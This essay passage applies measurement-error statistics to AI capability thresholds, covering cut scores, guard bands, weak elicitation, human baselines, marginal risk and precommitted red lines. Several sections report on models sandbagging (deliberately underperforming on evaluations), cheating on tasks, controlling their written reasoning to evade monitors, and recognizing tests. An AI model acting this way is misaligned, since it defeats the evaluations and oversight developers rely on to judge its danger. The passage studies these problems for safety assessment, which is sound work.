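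Another example in the guide shows what to do when the standard deviation is uncertain. A laboratory tests animals for nandrolone, a banned growth hormone that also occurs naturally, with a legal threshold of 2.00 micrograms per litre. To check its method, the laboratory added a known amount of the hormone to ten clean samples, and the measurements had a standard deviation of 0.20. Because ten samples give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, the guide multiplies it by 1.83, from the t-distribution, instead of 1.645. Adding the result to the threshold gives 2.37, and the laboratory treats any sample at or above that level as suspect.

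AI testers usually have far fewer than ten prompts or judges, which raises the multiplier sharply, to 2.92 with three conditions and 6.31 with two. If the standard error of 0.045 came entirely from a study of three conditions, the acceptance limit would fall from 0.53 to 0.47. With two conditions, it would fall to 0.32. A developer who studies only a few prompts can therefore end up able to clear almost no models.

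The laboratory also used its ten samples to check that its measurements were not systematically too high or too low. The guide assumes that inspectors have already corrected every systematic error they know of. A benchmark rarely has anything equivalent to a clean sample with a known amount of hormone. No one can give a model a known amount of capability and check whether the prompt brings it out.

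The guide separates the risk for one item from the risk across all items from a production line. The overall risk depends on how many items are near the limit, which is why Φ(λ) rises when the average model is far from the cut score. The risk also depends on what is already known about the item. Suppose a model scores 0.526, just low enough to be cleared. If earlier models of its kind had universe scores around 0.70, with a standard deviation of 0.10, the chance that this model's universe score is above 0.60 is about 14 percent. If their scores were around 0.40, with the same standard deviation, the chance is 1 percent. The 5 percent in the false-clearance calculation is the chance that a model exactly on the line gets cleared, not the chance that a cleared model is dangerous.

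### When the cut score is itself uncertain

All these calculations treat the threshold as exact, which is correct when it is set by rule, like a speed limit. But a pass mark of 0.60 may be an estimate of, for example, the score at which a student is competent or a model becomes dangerous, and then it has its own error.

Exam boards often ask a panel of experts to set the pass mark, or cut score. In the Angoff method, each expert estimates, for every question, the chance that a barely competent candidate would answer it correctly, and the average becomes the cut score. The experts are therefore another facet. Clauser, Kane and Clauser (2019) note in *Examining the Precision of Cut Scores Within a Generalizability Theory Framework* that disagreement among the experts adds error to the cut score, and that differences between panels may too.

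The method used to set the threshold also matters. In the Nedelsky method, experts look at each multiple-choice question, cross out the options that a barely competent candidate would recognize as wrong, and assume that the candidate guesses among the rest. With four options, the chance of a correct answer can only be 1/4, 1/3, 1/2 or 1. Brennan and Lockwood (1980), in *A comparison of the Nedelsky and Angoff cutting score procedures*, applied generalizability theory to both methods and concluded that this restriction could be a reason to seriously question using the Nedelsky method in some settings.

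Suppose five experts put the danger line at 0.50, 0.55, 0.60, 0.65 and 0.70. Their average is 0.60 with a standard error of 0.035. If this error is independent of the error in the model's score, the variances add up:

√(0.045² + 0.035²) = 0.057

The acceptance limit for a 5 percent risk then falls from 0.53 to 0.51, or lower still if we allow for the fact that five experts give only a rough estimate of how much experts disagree. Only more experts, or better agreement among them, would reduce the experts' part of the error; more questions or prompts for the model would not.

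An error in the cut score affects every model in the same direction. If the correct cut score is 0.55 but the testers use 0.60, with an acceptance limit of 0.53, a model exactly at 0.55 has a 30 percent chance of being cleared, six times the intended risk.

Some of the error can cancel if the experts set the cut score on the same questions that the models answer. Harder questions lower the models' scores, but they should also lower the experts' estimates of how many a borderline candidate would get right. To the extent that the experts judge the difficulty correctly, it cancels out of the comparison, as it does when two models answer the same questions. If testers apply a cut score from one set of questions to another, none of the difference in difficulty cancels.

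## Capability thresholds and safety red lines

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 AI companies promised to define thresholds at which severe risks from a model would become intolerable. They added that "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached" (quoted in Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*). A red line is a threshold that a model must never cross. In their safety frameworks, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI largely agree on which capabilities to watch, including cyberattacks, acting without human control and help with weapons of mass destruction.

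Many of these thresholds describe a capability in words. Anthropic distinguishes two levels of help with chemical and biological weapons. A model at CB-1 could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training to make a known weapon. A model at CB-2 could replace the experts whose scarcity holds back the development of new weapons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with stricter and looser safeguards, respectively, puts the model at CB-1 but below CB-2, "with some uncertainty".

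Developers can't safely test a model by letting it help build a weapon, so they give it harmless tasks and compare its score with a cutoff, called the line. The line stands for the threshold, which is a capability described in words. A model can score below the line and still have a capability above the threshold.

### From a described danger to a score

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) describes how Google DeepMind translates a capability threshold into a score on a set of tasks. The developer first describes a plausible route to serious harm, including who would cause it and what they would need from the model. It then writes tasks that require those abilities and chooses a score that corresponds to the threshold. If a model stays below that score, the developer can make an "inability" safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe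 because it lacks the capability to cause the harm.

Each step adds error that no variance component includes. The tasks may leave out a skill that matters, such as noticing that an experiment has gone wrong, or the chosen score may be too high. Raman and colleagues call capability an imperfect proxy for risk, and the score is in turn a proxy for capability.

Even an exact universe score can therefore mislead. Suppose that, across models, universe scores on a test of laboratory planning correlate at 0.8 with real usefulness to a weapons maker, and that both follow a bell curve. Suppose also that the line on the test and the threshold for real usefulness are both at the average. A model one standard deviation below the line then has a 9 percent chance of being above the threshold. More questions, prompts or judges would not lower this chance, because the universe score is already exact. Better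 tasks that raised the correlation to 0.95 would lower it to about 0.1 percent.

Developers often start by testing models on tasks that are easier than the dangerous ones. A model that fails them probably lacks the dangerous capability, but a model that passes may or may not have it. Once models score near the top of the scale, the test can no longer rule the capability out. Anthropic's best task-based evaluations of AI research had saturated by the summer of 2026, according to a blog post about its second risk report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

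### Two cases from 2026

Anthropic tested how well a "helpful-only" version of Mythos 5.1, without the usual safeguards, could run influence campaigns as an agent. The model scored within the range that Anthropic associates with its Tier 2 threshold for harmful manipulation. The system card's summary describes this result without giving the score or an error bar. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test seemed to be saturated and the targets were simulated people.

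Saturation is the better of the two reasons because it casts doubt only on high scores. A model that failed an easy test would still have shown a lack of skill. The objection to simulated people applies to low scores too. Real people might be easier or harder to manipulate than simulated ones, so a score below the range would not have been reassuring either. A developer who accepts such a test when a model scores low but sets it aside when the model scores high can use it only to clear models.

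The second case is AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic's threshold is "a doubling of the pace of progress beyond pre-AI-acceleration rates", according to *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (SiliconANGLE, 2026). In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic concluded that its models had not reached this threshold, but with less confidence than before. The most capable of them was Model 2, which only Anthropic's staff could use.

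According to *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, Mythos Preview scored 54.8 percent, Mythos 5 scored 50.3 percent and Model 2 scored 62.8 percent on a test of how well models can stand in for Anthropic's researchers. On AECI, an index of capability that Anthropic tracks over time, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead, or about a month of progress. Thezvi thinks the index probably understates the capability of Model 2, which Anthropic may not have equipped with general skills.

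Whether the differences in the first set of scores are significant depends on the number of tasks. If each task counts as solved or failed and the models' errors are independent, Model 2's 12.5-point lead over Mythos 5 is significant with about 120 tasks. The 4.5-point difference between Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 would require about 940. Pairing the results task by task would reduce the number of tasks needed in both cases.

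But neither score is on the same scale as the threshold. A model that can do 62.8 percent of a set of research tasks might speed up a company's progress by 10 percent or triple it, depending on how much the remaining work slows the researchers down.

Measuring the pace of progress directly is slow. Suppose that the index normally rises by 1.5 points a month, that the pace doubles to 3 points, and that each model's value has a standard error of 2 points. The rise between two models then has a standard error of 2.8 points. After two months, the doubled pace has added only 3 extra points, about one standard error. After six months it has added 9, a little over three standard errors. Testers could therefore be sure of the doubling only months after it began. They would also have to show that AI caused it, since more chips or staff can speed up progress too.

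METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, had access to a private version of Anthropic's risk report and to other unpublished data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of July 15, 2026 was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. The accompanying *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that neither METR's researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to combine it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot easily judge who is right.

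### What can move a score across the line

When a model is tested against a danger threshold, the main effects of the testing conditions can easily be larger than the interactions. The table shows hypothetical standard deviations, in percentage points, for a test with one set of items, one grader, one scaffold and one token budget (the most text a model may produce on a task).

| Condition | Shift common to all models | Interaction with the model |
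|---|---|---|
| Item difficulty | 2 | 2 |
| Grader strictness | 3 | 1 |
| Token budget | 5 | 2 |
| Scaffold | 5 | 4 |

Only the last column matters for a ranking. Its squares add up to 25, so the standard error of a model's standing is 5.0 points. A decision about whether a model crosses the threshold involves both columns, whose squares add up to 88, so the standard error is 9.4 points. Nearly half of the absolute error variance comes from the scaffold and more than a quarter from the token budget.

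Ranking can still help if we already know where one of the models stands relative to the threshold. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 concludes that the model is below the threshold for automated AI research because it was less capable than Mythos 5 on every automated evaluation. The argument works if Mythos 5 is below the threshold and the evaluations measure the relevant abilities. Conditions that shift both models' scores then do not affect the comparison.

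However, any error in the assessment of Mythos 5 carries over to the comparison. Suppose Mythos 5 scored 10 points below the line on the imaginary test. With a standard error of 9.4 points and no other information, the chance that it is really above the line is about 14 percent. If the testers know only that Sonnet 5 ranks lower, they can conclude that its chance is at most about 14 percent. If they also know that Sonnet 5 scored 15 points below Mythos 5, they can lower that limit to about 0.4 percent.

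Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 uses Mythos 5 as a reference too, but the two models are about equally capable at AI research, so the comparison alone provides no extra margin. The card also compares Opus 5 with Anthropic's researchers and engineers, and finds that the model is "not close to substituting" for them.

### Weak elicitation and deliberate underperformance

Generalizability theory treats the testers' scaffold and token budget as random draws from the acceptable ones, which is often wrong for a safety red line. Testers have limited time and money, while someone who wants to misuse a model can keep trying until something works. Shah and colleagues warn that such a person may put in much more effort than the developer did. Weak elicitation, meaning a poor attempt to get a model to show what it can do, makes scores too low far more often than too high.

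A red line concerns what a capable user could get from the model, which is close to the best result that any scaffold and prompt can produce. The average over acceptable conditions is therefore also the wrong quantity to compare with it. When Li and colleagues tested four scaffolds, Claude Opus 5 solved 41 percent of the command-line tasks on average but 57 percent with the best scaffold. If the red line were 50 percent, the average would be below it, although anyone who picked the best scaffold could exceed it.

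The highest of several scores is biased upwards. If four scaffolds were equally good and their scores had independent errors with a standard deviation of 6 points, the highest score would be about 6 points too high on average. Testers can avoid this bias by choosing the best scaffold on one set of tasks and measuring its score on another.

Let T be the score the model would reach with the best realistic elicitation, and b the shortfall in the actual test. The observed score is then

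X = T − b + Δ

where Δ is the random error. The mean squared error is σ²(Δ) + b². Sampling more questions, prompts and judges reduces the first term only. In the earlier calculation of false clearance, a model 4 points above the line, tested with a standard error of 4.5 points, scored below the line 19 percent of the time. If weak elicitation also costs the model 8 points, the figure is 81 percent. A perfectly precise test would raise it to 100 percent, because every measurement would put the model exactly 4 points below the line.

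The 7-point guard band from the same example would lower the risk in the biased test to 25 percent, still far above the intended 5 percent, because its formula accounts for random error but not for b.

A model may also do worse on purpose, which AI researchers call sandbagging. The coefficients cannot reveal this and may even rise. Suppose five models have universe scores of 50, 55, 60, 65 and 70, and the absolute error variance is 15. The variance of the universe scores is 62.5, so Φ is 0.81. If the best model deliberately performs like a model with a score of 30, it looks like the least dangerous of the five. The variance between the models nevertheless rises to 182.5 and Φ to 0.92, so the test looks more dependable.

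Safeguards can lower scores as well. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, explains that when outside testers used Claude Fable 5 through the programming interface, it refused questions that triggered its safeguards. The testers could count those questions as failures or let an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer them. Suppose Fable could solve 70 percent of the questions, whether or not they are blocked, and the safeguards block a fifth of them. Counting the blocked questions as failures gives a score of 56 percent. If Opus 4.8 solves half of them, the score is 66 percent. Both scores are below what Fable can do, and with a threshold of 60 percent, whether it crosses the threshold would depend on how the testers handle refusals.

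The appropriate score depends on the claim, as with scaffolds. The score with refusals describes the product that most customers use. A developer needs the score without refusals to know what someone could do with stolen weights or a way around the safeguards. Anthropic uses helpful-only versions in some of its tests for this reason. Outside testers could not do the same with Fable 5, because its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, was not publicly available.

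Detecting deliberate underperformance requires evidence other than scores. In 2025 METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an AI system reviewed GPT-5's written reasoning and helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming strategically. The review also found many cases of cheating, which biases scores upward. OpenAI's answers to a list of questions also made METR more confident that the measured capabilities were not misleading.

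Monitoring a model by reading its reasoning works less well if the model can control what it writes there. Mythos 5.1 is among the best models Anthropic has tested at controlling its written reasoning and at completing hidden side tasks without detection. Anthropic takes these results as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor, although Anthropic's monitoring found no sandbagging. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists two related limitations: models might have stronger covert capabilities than Anthropic believes, and they might recognize tests more often than it believes.

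### Human baselines

Some thresholds compare models with people. CB-2 is about replacing rare experts, and Anthropic bases its assessment of AI research partly on Mythos 5.1 being well below its human researchers. Testers can apply such a threshold by giving people the same items as the model and using the human average score as the cutoff.

The decision then becomes partly relative. If the items are unusually hard, both scores fall, and the margin between them changes less than either score. Suppose every person answers every item, and let ν(i) be the effect of item i on the average person's score. This effect cancels when the testers subtract the people's average from the model's. With nₚ people and nᵢ items, the error variance of the margin is

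σ²(margin) = σ²(mi)/nᵢ + σ²(p)/nₚ + σ²(pi)/(nᵢnₚ)

The first term covers items that are easier or harder for the model than for the average person, and the model's run-to-run noise. The second comes from the choice of people, who differ in skill. The third comes from each person's own strengths and weaknesses.

Suppose the people's skills have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, so σ²(p) is 0.0225, and σ²(mi) and σ²(pi) are both 0.12. The margin then has the following standard errors.

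| Items | People | Standard error of the margin |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 6.0 points |
| 400 | 10 | 5.1 points |
| 100 | 40 | 4.2 points |
| 400 | 40 | 2.9 points |

With ten people, even unlimited items would leave a standard error of 4.7 points. Recruiting more people reduces the error more than adding items does, but it's difficult when the threshold concerns rare experts. If the people and the model had answered different sets of 100 items, item difficulty would no longer cancel out, and with a σ²(i) of 0.10, the first standard error in the table would rise from 6.0 to 7.5 points.

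Other differences do not cancel. A new set of items can be harder for models but not for people, as in the CIFAR-10 retest. Models and experts also work under different conditions. Experts who are tired or badly paid set the threshold too low, which causes false alarms. A model with a small token budget may be wrongly cleared because it stays below a threshold set by experts who had a whole day for each task.

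The testers must also decide which human score sets the line. If they use the best score instead of the average, the line depends on how many people they recruit. With a standard deviation of 15 points, the best of 5 people is on average 17 points above the mean, the best of 10 is 23 above and the best of 20 is 28 above. A developer could therefore raise the line by 11 points by testing 20 people instead of 5, without changing the threshold it is supposed to represent. An average or a fixed percentile avoids this problem.

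### Marginal risk and the moving baseline

Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to what people can already do without it. Someone planning an attack gains little from a new model if an equally capable one is already available. Raman and colleagues recommend distinguishing "minimal" from "substantial" increases in risk by comparing each model with a suitable base case. If the base case is an existing model tested under the same conditions, shifts that affect both models equally cancel out of the comparison. In the imaginary test with four conditions, the difference between two models has a standard error of 7.1 points (√2 × 5.0), compared with 9.4 points for the level of a single model.

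The base case can also be people working without AI. Testers then typically assign people at random to work with or without the model. The two groups contain different people, so differences in skill do not cancel. With ten people in each group and a standard deviation of 20 points between people, the difference between the group averages has a standard error of 8.9 points and must exceed 17.5 points to be significant. If the model's true benefit were 15 points, the result would not be significant about 61 percent of the time. A result that isn't significant is therefore weak evidence that a model provides no help.

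The main objection to judging models by marginal risk is that the baseline moves. Suppose a company releases any model that scores no more than 5 points above the best one already available. The first model scores 45, the danger line is 60, and each new model scores 4 points higher than the last. After four more releases the score is 61, which is over the line even though each release added little. Two companies can also cross the line in small steps if each uses the other's latest model as its baseline. If the companies count only statistically significant differences, the steps can be larger still, because with a standard error of 7.1 points a difference has to reach 13.9 points to be significant.

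A fixed baseline lets gradual gains add up until they cross a threshold. Anthropic's threshold for AI research compares the current pace of progress with the pace before AI sped up the work. If it used the previous year's pace instead, progress could accelerate by half every year without ever reaching the required doubling. But an old score is not a fixed baseline if the testers have since changed the scaffold or the token budget, because the effects of those conditions no longer cancel when the old and new scores are compared. The testers would have to retest the old model under the new conditions.

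The base case should also account for safeguards by including only what an attacker can actually use. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 says that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. If another developer used that version as its base case, its own equally capable model might seem to add no risk, even if it released the model to everyone.

In its August report, Anthropic assessed both the absolute risk from its models and the marginal risk given what other companies' models can do, and thezvi welcomes this approach. A company that considers only marginal risk can correctly say that its own release changed little, even as the total risk from all companies' models keeps rising.

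### Precommitted lines or overall judgement

Raman and colleagues argue for setting thresholds in advance with adequate safety margins, and for involving people outside the companies. The thresholds should be "good, not perfect" and err on the side of safety. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes the same order of work in established risk management, where an organization sets its criteria for acceptable risk at the planning stage and later compares the results with them.

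An advance commitment makes it harder for a developer to explain away an inconvenient result. Suppose a test catches 95 percent of dangerous models, but the developer reviews each alarm and dismisses 40 percent of the correct ones. Only 57 percent of dangerous models are then caught, so the rate of false clearances is 43 percent rather than the 5 percent the developer publishes for the test.

A review can also improve decisions. If the reviewers dismissed 10 percent of the correct alarms and 80 percent of the false ones, the false-clearance rate would rise to about 15 percent, while a false-alarm rate of 30 percent would fall to 6 percent. Whether this is better overall depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does and how well the reviewers can tell correct alarms from false ones. A company with a product ready for release also has a strong incentive to dismiss its alarms as false.

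Developers should honour their thresholds even when they think a particular crossing shouldn't count, thezvi argues, because that is the purpose of a commitment. thezvi accepts that developers may relax a rule if they have good evidence, since otherwise they would be afraid to adopt strong ones, but thinks the bar should be much higher than it is, especially when a release is pending. The August report reworded two of Anthropic's thresholds. The new threshold for novel biological weapons depends only on whether a model can replace scarce experts, and thezvi worries that this leaves out other routes to the same harm.

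The case for overall judgement is that no single score captures the danger. Tests saturate, simulated people differ from real ones, and a model can be dangerous in ways the tasks do not cover. Some researchers would define thresholds by the likelihood and severity of harm. Raman and colleagues reply that estimates of rare catastrophes rely on debatable assumptions and may produce a very broad range instead of a clear line.

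Anthropic claimed in February 2026 that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR (2026) reviewed this claim and agreed with it, but found the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate. METR would probably have disagreed based on that evidence alone, but was persuaded by its own later tests of Claude Opus 4.6 and by the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

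Anthropic's evidence included a survey of its own staff about the model. METR criticized the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one, which matters in a small survey. If none of 20 randomly chosen employees thinks that a model could replace a researcher, up to 14 percent of all employees might still think so, at 95 percent confidence. More respondents would narrow this range but would not correct a misleading question, because everyone answers the same wording.

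In October 2026 METR published a review of a different part of the August report, which covered the risk that Anthropic's models would cause catastrophic harm by acting against the company's intentions. Anthropic had judged this risk to be low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) also gave low risk as their best guess, but they based it mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on safeguards and alignment training, which is meant to make a model behave as its developer intends. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect the risk if it were higher.

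The verdict may well have been right, but the method had little power as a threshold test. A method that would have returned "low" whether the risk was low or high provides no evidence either way. Limited capabilities also provide less reassurance with each new model. The review was relatively light and used only the internal version of the risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it made no redactions, and Jurkovic and colleagues did not change any of their conclusions while Anthropic reviewed their work.

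Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Without them, there is no accepted scale on which to draw a red line. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on those benchmarks. Cotra argues for publishing the evidence, because nobody can develop safety standards from opaque judgement.

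Numerical thresholds therefore seem more defensible for capabilities than for intentions, because a low score under strong elicitation puts an upper bound on what a model can do. Even for capabilities, a developer needs to decide in advance what an inconclusive result means. One possible rule is to treat the threshold as crossed until a better test shows otherwise. Under that rule, the developer would have responded to the manipulation result for Mythos 5.1 by taking precautions first and running a test with real people later.

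### False clearance, false alarms and safety buffers

No test eliminates both kinds of mistake, so the line has to reflect how bad each one is. If a false clearance costs L times as much as a false alarm, the expected cost is lowest when the developer treats a model as dangerous whenever the probability that it is dangerous exceeds

1 / (1 + L)

This is about 5 percent when L is 20 and about 2 percent when L is 50. In the example from metrology, the same benchmark score left a 14 percent chance of danger for one kind of model and 1 percent for another, so either ratio would rule out clearing the first model but allow clearing the second. For a catastrophe, L could be in the thousands, and hardly any realistic benchmark could then justify clearing a model with capabilities near the threshold.

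False alarms also do harm, because precautions affect legitimate users. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because of the model's stronger cyber capabilities, and it expects the safeguards to keep blocking some harmless requests. Much of this burden falls on biologists and security researchers. If alarms are frequent and nearly always false, a developer will also face pressure to relax the threshold.

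Developers can match their precautions to their uncertainty about whether a model crosses a threshold. Anthropic judged Fable 5.1 to be below CB-2 but kept the biological safeguards it had used for Fable 5, which reduces the damage if that judgment is wrong. Safeguards can also fail. The August report disclosed that one of Anthropic's classifiers, the programs meant to detect dangerous requests, had an eleven-month gap that the company had not noticed earlier.

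A safety buffer is the distance between the danger line and the lower score at which the developer acts. It has to cover incomplete elicitation and later improvements in scaffolds, as well as the random error that the guard band allows for. Suppose the danger line is 60 and the guard band is 7 points. A second team with more time gets 5 more points out of the same model, so the testers subtract another 5 for elicitation. Better scaffolds raise the score of an unchanged model by 2 points a month, and the next test is four months away, so the testers subtract another 8. The developer should then act at a score of 40.

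The 5 points are a lower bound on the elicitation shortfall, because a third team might get a higher score. They also don't cover deliberate underperformance, which could lower the score by any amount. If testers have reason to suspect it, no fixed buffer is enough, and a low score should not count as evidence of safety.

Errors may also be correlated across tests. If ten dangerous models each have an independent 5 percent chance of being falsely cleared, the chance that at least one is cleared is about 40 percent. If the error comes entirely from a shift that all ten tests share, such as one caused by a weak scaffold, and the models are equally far above the threshold, the chance is 5 percent, but all ten are then cleared.
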